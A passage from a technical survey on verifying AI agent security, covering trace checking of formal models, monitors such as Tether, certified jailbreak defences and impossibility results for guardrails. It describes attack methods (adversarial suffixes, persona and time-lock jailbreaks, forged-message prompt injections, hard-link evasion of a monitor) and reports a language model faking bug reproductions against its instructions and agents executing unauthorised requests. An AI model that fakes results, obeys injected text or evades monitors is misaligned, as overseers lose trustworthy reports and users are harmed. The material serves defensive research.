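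Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, did this for a Microsoft platform that keeps a tamper-evident record on several servers. Its protocol started out as Raft but has changed so much that the proofs of Raft no longer apply. The formal model is in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. The researchers added 15 logging statements to the test setup and had a program check every recorded run against the formal model. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of complete runs that fit the log, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of runs that the formal model allows. The run passes if

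$$\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{S} \neq \varnothing.$$

$\mathcal{T}$ can contain many runs because the log is incomplete. For example, the log does not record lost messages, so the checker must allow for the possibility at every step that some may have been lost. The checker needs to find only one run that fits the log. For another, simpler formal model, which describes what users of the platform can observe, searching for one such run took less than a second, while enumerating them all took about an hour.

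The project found six serious bugs in the protocol before they affected any customer. Once enough servers have stored an entry in the record, the entry counts as committed and must never change or disappear.

| Bug | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| During a change of servers, the code counted votes across the old and new groups together, so two leaders could win | An exhaustive search of a bounded version of the formal model, for 48 hours on a 128-core machine |
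| A leader could commit old entries without the confirmation that Raft requires | Reading the code to prepare for the comparison |
| A rejection message could make the leader commit entries wrongly | Checking recorded runs, then simulating the formal model |
| A server could delete committed entries | Checking recorded runs of existing tests |
| A server could acknowledge entries that did not match the leader's | Checking recorded runs, during work on the previous bug |
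| A retiring server could stop participating too early, leaving the system stuck | Simulating the formal model after making it more accurate |

The third bug shows how the two kinds of evidence work together. In the formal model, a number in the leader's memory stays the same after a rejection, but in a recorded run it went down. This looked like a harmless optimisation. The researchers changed one line of the formal model to match the code, and a simulation then found a sequence of 34 states in which the leader wrongly committed entries. Comparing the run with the formal model had revealed the difference, but the researchers had to analyse the corrected formal model to learn that it was dangerous.

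The fourth bug occurred during existing tests that the code had been passing. Those tests checked for errors only at certain points, while the trace checker compared every logged step with the formal model.

Before the team began checking traces, they had been fixing safety problems that existed only in the formal model, while the code had bugs that analyzing the model could not reveal. Aligning the model and the code took about two engineer-months for the main protocol. The evidence that the code conforms to the model is still much more limited than the evidence about the model itself. Searches of the model covered about 100 million states, whereas tests of the code reached roughly ten thousand at most.

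### Formal models written by language models

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, July 2026) is a system that automates most of this work. Language models read a program, write a TLA+ description of it, insert the logging and check recorded runs against the description. If a run doesn't fit, they repair the description or the logging. The TLC model checker, which is conventional software, then searches the description for states that violate the program's rules, and the language models try to reproduce each violation in the real code.

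The researchers applied their method to 48 systems, including MongoDB, and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the researchers reported. A typical check took under four hours and cost $57. The language model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to repair its first formal model for all 48 systems.

Checking a formal model against recorded runs can expose a model that is too strict. But a language model that has to make the runs fit may do so by making the formal model too permissive. Checking the formal model against safety rules can expose this error. In Apache Kudu's version of Raft, for example, a server should delete entries from its log only if they conflict with the leader's. One repair to the formal model let the server overwrite the end of its log in every case. The recorded runs then fitted, but a delayed message could now delete committed entries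 in the formal model. The model checker TLC found the error because these deletions broke the rule that servers must agree on committed entries.

Many errors remain after the first check, which compares the formal model with recorded runs. *Specula* tried to reproduce rule violations from formal models that had passed this check. Of these violations, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the formal model or the rules. These mistakes do little harm when the goal is to find bugs, because trying to reproduce each violation in the code filters out most false alarms.

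A security claim is more vulnerable to the opposite mistake, in which the formal model omits something the code can do. If no recorded run includes that behavior, the search finds no violation and there is nothing to reproduce. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees that the formal model is complete. Results also depend on the language model. On five of the systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 10 bugs, while Opus 4.8 found 62. Sonnet also faked six reproductions by putting the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

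### Why conformance may not preserve secrecy

Some conclusions proved about a formal model hold for the code even if the model allows runs that the code never produces. Suppose no run in the model sends a Fetch request after an email, and the model allows every run of the code. Then no run of the code sends a Fetch request after an email either.

Secrecy is different. Consider a specification in which a program holds a secret bit and may output either 0 or 1. An observer learns nothing from the specification, since both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Now suppose the code always outputs the secret bit. Writing $\mathrm{Spec}(s)$ and $\mathrm{Code}(s)$ for the possible outputs with secret $s$,

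$$\mathrm{Spec}(0) = \mathrm{Spec}(1) = \{0, 1\}, \qquad \mathrm{Code}(s) = \{s\} \subseteq \mathrm{Spec}(s).$$

If a specification allows every run of a program, the program will pass any number of trace checks, but it can still reveal an entire secret. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. Refinement means turning a loose specification into a more definite program.

Noninterference concerns how runs with different secrets compare, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperties for properties of whole sets of runs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) cites Clarkson and Schneider's 2010 paper to explain why a monitor that watches one run at a time cannot precisely guarantee noninterference.

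The paradox matters for agents because their formal models usually leave the language model free to do anything. Suppose the formal model of an assistant allows it to fetch either of two weather pages after looking up Alice's account number. Code that picks the page based on whether the number is odd or even would conform to the formal model.

One remedy is to leave no free choices in the comparison. The tester fixes a table $c$ that lists the language model's reply to every possible conversation, as Garby and colleagues do in the theorem about their interpreter. For a given secret and table, the formal model then has exactly one correct output, and the code must produce it. If it does so in every case, noninterference carries over:

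$$\mathrm{Code}(s_1, c) = \mathrm{Spec}(s_1, c) = \mathrm{Spec}(s_2, c) = \mathrm{Code}(s_2, c).$$

The middle equality is the theorem about the formal model, and the outer two are conformance.

A tester can also look for leaks in the code by running it twice with different account numbers and everything else the same, including the table of replies. Any difference in what the attacker can see is a leak. With a live language model, the tester would have to compare how often each output appears over many runs. For example, if the code outputs the secret bit 90% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise, both outputs are possible with either secret, but an attacker who sees one output can guess the secret with 90% accuracy.

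Alice's fence avoids the problem because its main rule, that no Fetch request goes out after an email, applies to each run separately. Ordinary conformance tests are enough to check such rules.

### Effects that do not appear in the output

A conformance test can detect only differences in what it compares. *SINGED*, a benchmark from September 2026, shows what a comparison of outputs can miss. It was inspired by a real copy of OpenAI's tool for removing personal information from documents. Someone had published the copy on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, and it also loaded software for stealing data.

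In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built counterfeit tools for tasks such as redacting documents, transcribing speech and unpacking archives. Each returns the same output as an honest tool on the test inputs, but also does something forbidden, such as sending data over the network or reading an unrelated file. They prove that a checker given only the request, the input and the output cannot tell the tools apart. It receives identical information in both cases, so if the honest tool and the counterfeit are equally likely, no such checker can be right more than half the time.

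The experiments measured how often agents run counterfeit tools. Seven language-model releases never ran a counterfeit when they could also choose from two genuine tools, but they ran it in 55 of 175 cases (31%) when it was the only tool available. The 31% is the rate at which agents accepted the counterfeit, which is itself designed to misbehave on every test input.

Reading a tool's code before choosing helped agents most when the harmful statement was in the main file. When the statement was in another file that the tool loaded, agents sometimes missed it even after comparing all three tools.

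A tester might run a redaction tool for Alice on a million documents and find that every output matches the formal model, but miss that the tool also uploads the originals. The comparison must include every effect the attacker could exploit, such as network requests and changes to files. A real counterfeit could also be harder to catch than those in *SINGED*, for example because it misbehaves only on rare inputs.

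### Agent systems with a gap between proof and code

Zheng and Yang's prototype, CONTINUITY, is meant to keep security information intact as a request passes between components. Suppose a user approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter replaces that name with a bank account number. A compromised adapter could insert the attacker's account number and sign the result. The signature would be valid, but it proves only that the adapter produced the number. CONTINUITY therefore also requires a signed entry from a trusted directory that links merchant 9 to that account.

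The 2,560 attacks that failed against CONTINUITY consist of 20 variations on each combination of fault and domain. The same attacks caused harm 65.6% of the time in the strongest of the incomplete designs that Zheng and Yang tested for comparison, so they can be effective. But they are variations on faults that the researchers thought of, and the count of 2,560 overstates how wide a range of attacks was tested. The security argument also assumes that the directory is truthful, that attackers have not stolen the most important keys, and that every route to the outside world passes through the checks. The prototype tests do not establish that these assumptions hold in a real deployment.

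Tether, from November 2026, deals with agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. A monitor cannot reliably predict what a command will do from its text, so Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls and translates them into simple actions, such as "copy file A to file B" or "upload file B". A policy engine written in Lean checks these actions, and Tether makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

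Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their policy has seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local machines. The theorems are about simplified actions, so they hold for a real computer only if the translation from real actions to simplified ones misses nothing.

To test the translation, the researchers generate random sequences of file operations and process each in two ways. In the first, they give the policy engine the operations directly as a list of simple actions. In the second, a program writes a real script that carries out the same operations by randomly chosen means, such as an ordinary copy command or a chain of several programs. Tether then runs the script and infers the actions. The policy engine should reach the same decision both times. If it denies an upload in the first case but allows it in the second,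 the translation has lost track of secret data. If it allows the upload in the first case but denies it in the second, the error is only a false alarm.

The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get around Tether in ten tasks. The model succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third. One of the gaps involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. If the translation doesn't recognise that two names belong to one file, an agent may be able to upload a secret file under a name with a public label. The theorems about the policy are true whether or not the translation handles hard links, so proving them could not have revealed this gap. The test was small and used only one attacking model, and the researchers discarded any command that used features Tether does not yet cover.

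On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope, but also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. That rate would probably be higher on other benchmarks, because the researchers had refined the policy using runs from these two. The scope excludes between 22% and 28% of the recorded runs, where whether the agent does harm depends on the meaning of what it writes. For example, no rule about the flow of data can detect that an agent has added malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit.

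Translation errors can also go unnoticed when several programs share the same translation. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked recorded attacks against rules such as "no deletion without prior approval". Four checking programs, one of them with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks. This is good evidence that all four apply the rules correctly. But a simple keyword search had already sorted the agents' tool calls into categories such as "approval" and "deletion". On AgentDojo, the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and some calls that only read data counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%. Comparing the four programs could not have exposed the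 mistakes, because all four would have received the same wrong categories.

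## Proofs and certificates about the language model's own outputs

Sistla and colleagues excluded from Tether's scope the runs in which harm depends on the meaning of what the agent writes. Many safety rules concern such harm. Suppose Alice's assistant must never explain how to build a bomb. The explanation would be part of an ordinary reply, so a monitor of tool calls would have no call to deny. Either the language model has to refuse, or a filter has to recognise the harmful request or answer. Researchers have proved that some filters catch every attack of a certain kind, and also that no filter can catch everything.

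### Harm has no formula

"The reply is harmful" is hard to write as a formula, unlike "the account number reaches the attacker's server." In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main obstacle to proofs about safety filters. Researchers can prove that no slight change to the pixels alters an image classifier's output. Text has no good equivalent of a slight change, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

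Kezins and colleagues therefore defined harm by example. A classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the text if the total is high enough. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers and drew boxes around the resulting points. If number $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$ in a box, the lowest total anywhere in that box is

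$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $b$ a constant. If $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

All three classifiers failed this test with every arrangement of boxes. The failures are hard to interpret because a failing point may not correspond to any text, and the method cannot convert points back into text. The boxes are also a poor formal model of toxicity, although the arithmetic is exact. For the classifier based on Llama 3.1, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back for testing, so even a successful proof would have given no assurance about the other 77%.

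A narrower property can be easier to specify. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) study language models with a single job, such as customer support, and bound the probability that an adversarial prompt produces text outside that domain. This guarantee applies to the output itself, but it doesn't cover harm within the domain, such as a bank's support assistant giving a customer false information about a loan.

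### Erase-and-check

A certificate can also take a filter's verdict as given and prove that attackers cannot change it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a method of this kind, called erase-and-check. Other researchers had just shown that adding about 20 nonsense tokens to the end of a harmful request could make chatbots comply. The method has three steps:

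1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then remove the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. Once the procedure has removed exactly as many tokens as the attacker added, what remains is $P$. If the filter flags $P$, the procedure therefore rejects the attack. The argument makes no use of what $\alpha$ contains, so it covers strings that nobody has thought of yet. For requests drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{H}$,

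$$\Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check flags } P + \alpha] \;\ge\; \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{filter flags } P] \quad \text{for every } |\alpha| \le d.$$

The left-hand side covers attacked requests, and the right-hand side is a rate that testers can measure on plain requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests from a public collection. A small trained classifier, DistilBERT, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. By the zero-failure bound, it could still miss up to 2.5% of similar requests, and perhaps more of those from other sources, since its training data came from the same collection. The proof extends the measured rate from plain requests to attacked ones but cannot make the measurement more accurate.

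The protection is still substantial. When Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT without erasing anything, attacks that added 20 tokens caused it to miss every harmful request.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The table gives this number for an input of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may be the attacker's.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
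|---|---|
| One block at the end | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

Against scattered tokens, DistilBERT already needed 28 seconds per prompt to allow for six of them.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm, because a harmless prompt gets through only if the filter accepts every version. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand at random, the procedure would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 84% with 1,811. In practice, the versions of a prompt are similar, so the errors overlap and the procedure rejects far fewer harmless prompts. DistilBERT, which had been trained on shortened harmless prompts, accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts even when the procedure allowed for a block of 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell noticeably as the block grew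 to 12 tokens.

The theorem assumes that the attack contains the original request intact, with extra tokens around or inside it, so its threat model excludes attackers who rewrite the request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested the method on persona attacks, which spread the harmful intent through a role-playing frame. Removing up to half the prompt, 198 tokens on average, did not change the filter's classification, because no shortened version was a plain harmful request. The audit found that the defence failed exactly where the theorem's assumption did not hold. The attacks therefore succeeded without contradicting the theorem, as with the Wi-Fi handshake.

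### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Many later certificates use smoothing. A smoothing defence makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, gives each to the language model, and refuses if most of the responses are refusals. This works against optimised nonsense strings because they tend to fail when a few characters change. The first certificate of this type, for a defence called SmoothLLM, assumed that an attack always fails once $k$ characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that success rates decline gradually, and assumes instead that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This assumption is more realistic, but the evidence for it comes from two known attack methods, and a new attack may be less fragile.

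Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, also repair each altered copy, for instance by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, before the language model answers. Let $\alpha$ now be the probability that the language model refuses a single copy. With $N$ copies, the defence refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

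For 100 copies and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, an $\alpha$ of at least 62% is enough. The formula is correct, but $\alpha$ depends on the attack. If an attacker finds a wording that the language model refuses only 30% of the time, a vote among 100 copies will almost always let it through, so voting makes the defence worse. To guarantee a high $\alpha$, Lin and colleagues assume that it rises at least in proportion to the amount of alteration, but an attacker need not write prompts for which that is true. The guarantee in their title therefore depends on experimental results for the attacks they tried.

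*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this weakness. It takes the average score $g(x)$ that a defence gives to random alterations of a prompt $x$, and calculates a lower bound on that average for every prompt within distance $d$ of $x$ by solving a version of the knapsack problem, the puzzle of packing the most value into a limited space. If the bound is above the threshold, no attack within that distance succeeds. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts smoothing to text by randomly removing parts of the input (random ablation), because the continuous noise used for images makes no sense for words. Certificates like these cover the worst case only within a limit on how much the attacker changes, and Alice's attacker, who writes the whole email, has no such limit.

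Another certificate covers attackers who tamper with training data. It builds on a method that trains many classifiers on separate portions of the data and picks the output with the most votes, so that one altered example can change at most one vote. If the winner leads by at least $2k+1$ votes, $k$ altered examples cannot change the result, so a vote of 60 to 39 withstands ten altered examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over directly to written text because each token depends on all the earlier ones. A certificate for the tenth token is void if the attacker can change the third.

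### Filters that make no mistakes

Every certificate so far leaves some attacks uncovered. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) establishes when a filter can block all harmful outputs and nothing else. It models a policy as a set $B$ of forbidden texts and calls such a filter exact, meaning both sound and complete. If the language model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can determine, for any text, whether it belongs to $B$.

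An algorithm that decides whether a text is in $B$ can serve as the filter. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists. Given any text, a program can search for a prompt and random choices that make the language model produce it, then run the filter on the result. The filter's output determines whether the text is in $B$.

A filter can exactly enforce a list of banned phrases, but no filter can exactly enforce the policy "never output a program that deletes Alice's files". For any calculation, someone can write a program that carries it out and then deletes the files if the calculation ends. An exact filter would have to determine whether each such calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about guardrails that check programs before they run. It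 adds that no finite blacklist is sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

These results still allow many useful defences. A sound filter can exist if it is allowed to block some harmless programs. A monitor that can stop every deletion enforces the rule exactly, without anyone having to judge the program in advance. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, a long enough list of approved texts gives a sound filter that rarely blocks anything harmless, though no general algorithm can compile such lists for every policy.

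Real language models also have a maximum output length, so the forbidden texts are finite in number and an exact filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous table. The theorem shows that no single method can build such a filter for every maximum length, but not that the filter for a particular length would be large or slow. It is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises perfect judgment of arbitrary programs, but it has little bearing on a filter for bomb instructions.

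Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already looked for a result that holds for outputs of limited length. They assume that the language model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as shifting each letter three places in the alphabet. They also assume that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Let $y$ be a forbidden text and $x$ a permitted one. Some reversible transformation turns $y$ into $x$. Since the user might know how to undo it, $x$ could be an encoding of $y$, and the policy would have to forbid $x$ too. The policy must therefore permit every text or none.

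The argument gives the attacker too much leeway by allowing any transformation. A user whose decoder turns "have a nice day" into bomb instructions must already have the instructions in the decoder. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually don't know which outputs will pass and have to use general methods such as encryption. Encrypted text often looks like gibberish, and a strict filter could block gibberish, though that would make the system somewhat less useful to honest users.

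Glukhov and colleagues also describe a second, more practical attack, the mosaic prompt, in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that have innocent uses on their own. A filter that judges each reply separately cannot prevent this attack without blocking the innocent uses too. They recommend access controls and monitoring of users, and note that a service restricted to pre-approved outputs would avoid many of these problems but be much less useful.

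### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them. NIST (2026) presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

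*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Its formal model consists of an infinite set of forbidden prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof.

1. Choose a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
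3. Write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs, and outputs the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. The program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed amount for the rest. For large $n$ this is less than $n$ bits, so if the program ever output a prompt $x$, the statement about $x$ would be false.
5. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement, even for the prompts of which it is true.

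This establishes a limit on what can be proved about the length of programs. But a guardrail has to recognise that $x$ is forbidden, and the proof does not show that this is impossible. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, but a simple word search catches them all. Step 3 even requires the program to go through the forbidden prompts, which it can do only if it can identify them. Vassilev's second theorem, for language models with limited input length, has the same gap because its proof uses the same statement about program length.

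The conclusion may still be right for the policies that people care about. Vassilev also argues informally that language offers endless ways to hide an intention. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or mathematics, or a request for help with a crime. The adaptive attacks on published filters are better evidence for this view than the theorem is. Vassilev's advice is sensible whether or not the proof supports it. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage, with the aim of making a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend.

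In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study defences that rewrite a prompt before the language model receives it. They prove that such a defence cannot make every output strictly safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that nearby prompts stay close together after rewriting. In a simple example, prompts lie along a line, their risk rises from 0 to 1, and a risk below 0.5 counts as safe. The defence leaves every prompt with a risk below 0.5 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave unchanged the prompt with a risk of exactly 0.5, which is not strictly safe.

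This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary filter, which is discontinuous because it replaces a prompt with a refusal as soon as the risk reaches 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues also prove related results without assuming continuity. They state that none of their theorems rules out safer training, changes to the language model's design, or defences that give up some usefulness.

### Requests that a fast filter cannot read

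Companies usually want a filter to be much cheaper to run than the language model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in computing power can be fatal. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to finish but has a shortcut for whoever set it. The puzzle is to compute

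$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a person without $p$ and $q$ has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent first. If $t$ is a billion and $n$ has 2,048 bits, the attacker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion.

The attack then works as follows:

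1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of the puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. The attacker runs a text generator with these digits in place of its usual random choices, and gets a prompt that reads like any other.
3. The language model under attack works back from the wording to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
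4. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot reliably distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem states that a language model of this kind exists, and Ball and colleagues admit that their construction is contrived. Their model has the decoding routine built in, whereas an ordinary language model would treat the prompt as the harmless text it appears to be. An attacker could add decoding instructions to the prompt, but a filter could then look for them.

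The result therefore refutes the claim that a fast filter can make any language model safe, whoever built it. This matters to a company that buys a language model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because a malicious supplier could add a hidden decoder. The result does not show that filters must fail on a language model without a hidden decoder. It also leaves open whether a filter as powerful as the language model, or a method that inspects the network's internals, could work.

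Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check outputs, including filters that run for longer than the language model. In their proof, the language model hides a puzzle in its reply, and whether the reply counts as harmful depends on what the solved puzzle contains. Bomb instructions in plain English contain no such puzzle, so the theorem does not establish whether a filter can recognise them.

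### Two situations that look the same

Some attacks succeed because the agent lacks a fact. Suppose a company uses an assistant to pay refunds, and the assistant receives an email saying "this request has been approved by the department head". The assistant should pay if that is true but not otherwise. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on such cases.

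In their formal model, the agent receives an observation made up of verified facts and unverified claims. Take one situation in which the payment is right and another in which an attacker has produced exactly the same observation. The agent pays with some probability $p$, which must be the same in both. Its chance of error is $p$ when the approval is fake and $1-p$ when it is genuine, so

$$p + (1-p) = 1,$$

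and at least one of the two chances is 50% or more. A more intelligent language model would do no better, since the missing fact is not in its input.

The proof is short, and its conclusion depends on whether such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't establish that one exists in every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. The refund assistant has the problem until it can look up approvals in a record that the sender cannot alter. Alice's email summariser does not have it, because her task gives no email a legitimate reason to trigger a web request. The "always" in their paper's title is a prediction about increasingly independent agents, which the theorem alone does not support.

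Their experiments tested an agent without such checks. A language model wrote emails meant to make an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send replies that its user had not authorised, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. An assistant with access to the user's sent mail could have checked whether the user had sent it, so the high success rate is due more to a missing check than to a permanent limitation of the assistant.

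Another experiment, which involved no deception, used 100 email threads that each combined a request the user had authorised with one the user had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because a clearer instruction prevented most of them.

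## Matching each premise of a security claim to its evidence

Alice wants to know that no email can make her assistant send her account number to an attacker. The fence theorem supports this claim for a formal model, but her assistant is a program connected to a real mail account and a commercial language model. To apply the theorem to the real assistant, she needs further premises about its code, its configuration and what outsiders can see. Proof can support only some of these premises.

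### An argument for Alice's assistant

Dongol lists seven deployment assumptions:

- Trusted execution: a trusted program carries out the plan, so the language model cannot skip or change a step.
- Complete mediation: the language model has no route to a tool or an untrusted source that bypasses the monitor, and the monitor handles requests one by one.
- Mediated reads: an email's text enters the prompt only after the monitor has allowed the read.
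- Silent denials: a denied request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- Limited observation: the attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor what the assistant does internally.
- Fresh sessions: when a new session starts, the language model retains nothing from untrusted text in earlier ones.
- Trusted channels: the attacker cannot write to the sources that the plan treats as trusted.

Suppose the monitor withdraws both Fetch and Inbox as soon as it has allowed the assistant to read one email. Every assumption then has a job in the argument:

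1. Before the read, the prompt contains nothing that the attacker wrote. Fresh sessions exclude leftovers from yesterday's email, trusted channels exclude text planted in the account record, and mediated reads exclude an early look at today's email.
2. Up to that point the assistant follows its plan (trusted execution), and the plan fetches nothing.
3. The monitor withdraws both tools before the email's text arrives. Every later request goes to the monitor (complete mediation), which denies it.
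4. The attacker sees no trace of the denied requests (silent denials) or of the assistant writing and displaying the summary (limited observation).
5. So no email can make the assistant send the attacker anything, including the account number.

This argument is narrower than the fence theorem because it does not cover plans that send messages. But it does cover a case the theorem excludes, in which a language model reads the account number before deciding whether to obey the email. The argument still holds there because every request fails after the model reads the number, whatever prompted the request.

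An assistant that has to send things needs a weaker claim, for instance that no email can make it reveal more than Alice's calendar. Write $\delta(s)$ for the part of the secrets $s$ that the plan may disclose. Dongol proves that if the reference agent, which never obeys untrusted text, discloses at most $\delta(s)$, then so does any agent that is secure relative to it:

$$\delta(s_1) = \delta(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Obs}(s_1, a) = \mathrm{Obs}(s_2, a) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

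Someone can therefore work out the limit from the plan alone, without considering injections. For Alice's summariser, $\delta$ is a constant because the plan discloses nothing.

### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence that suits it | What would refute it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is valid in the formal model | Machine-checked proof | A faulty step that the proof checker missed | Whether the definitions fit Alice's attacker |
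| The monitor's code follows the fence rule | Exhaustive test, plus a code audit for hidden state | One case in which code and rule disagree | Hidden state that the auditor overlooked |
| Trusted execution | Code audit, conformance tests with scripted replies | A reply that changes the order of the steps | Rare paths, such as a retry after a crash |
| Complete mediation | Code audit, attack exercise, monitoring in use | A request in the network log that is missing from the monitor's log | Routes that a later update adds |
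| Mediated reads | Code audit, conformance tests | Email text in a prompt before the monitor allowed the read | Previews and notifications |
| Silent denials | Paired test runs with different account numbers | A difference that outsiders can see | Effects that nobody recorded, such as timing |
| Limited observation | Attack exercise, monitoring in use | A request to an outside server when Alice opens the summary | Other mail apps and later versions |
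| Fresh sessions | Code audit, tests with a planted phrase | The phrase turns up in the next session | Storage at the language model's provider |
| Trusted channels | Solver proof about the access rules, audit of who can write | An outsider's text in the account record | Stolen passwords |

Proof covers the first row and part of the last. Dongol's formalisation is about 31,600 lines long, written in the proof checker Isabelle. Claude helped write the theorems and proofs, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because Isabelle checked them all. People had to compare the definitions with the paper, and even a precise definition can leave out something important.

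One of Dongol's definitions has a gap of this kind. Suppose the monitor lets an assistant fetch only one newsletter page. An injection could make the assistant request the newsletter if Alice's account number is even and the attacker's page if it is odd. The monitor allows the first request and denies the second, so an attacker who can see requests for the newsletter learns one bit of the account number. The definition behind the fence theorem does not count this as a leak, because it compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker. A stricter definition that also tracks when each step happens does count it as a leak. Alice's summariser sends nothing, so the gap does not affect her, but it would if someone added a newsletter feature.

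Complete mediation looks like the hardest premise to audit, because a bypass could be anywhere in the assistant's code. The audit is smaller if only the monitor has the mailbox password and a network connection, since an auditor can then check those two facts and ignore most of the remaining code. Agents that issue several tool calls at once also need a queue in front of the monitor, because the proof assumes that requests arrive in some order.

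To test whether denials are silent, a tester can use Dongol's insecure examples as inputs for paired runs. Each example consists of two secrets, one text from the attacker and the observation that distinguishes the two runs. If the runs look the same from outside, the result supports the premise only for the emails tested and the channels recorded.

The doubts about separate premises add up. If premise $i$ is false with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$, then

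$$P(\text{at least one premise is false}) \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_9,$$

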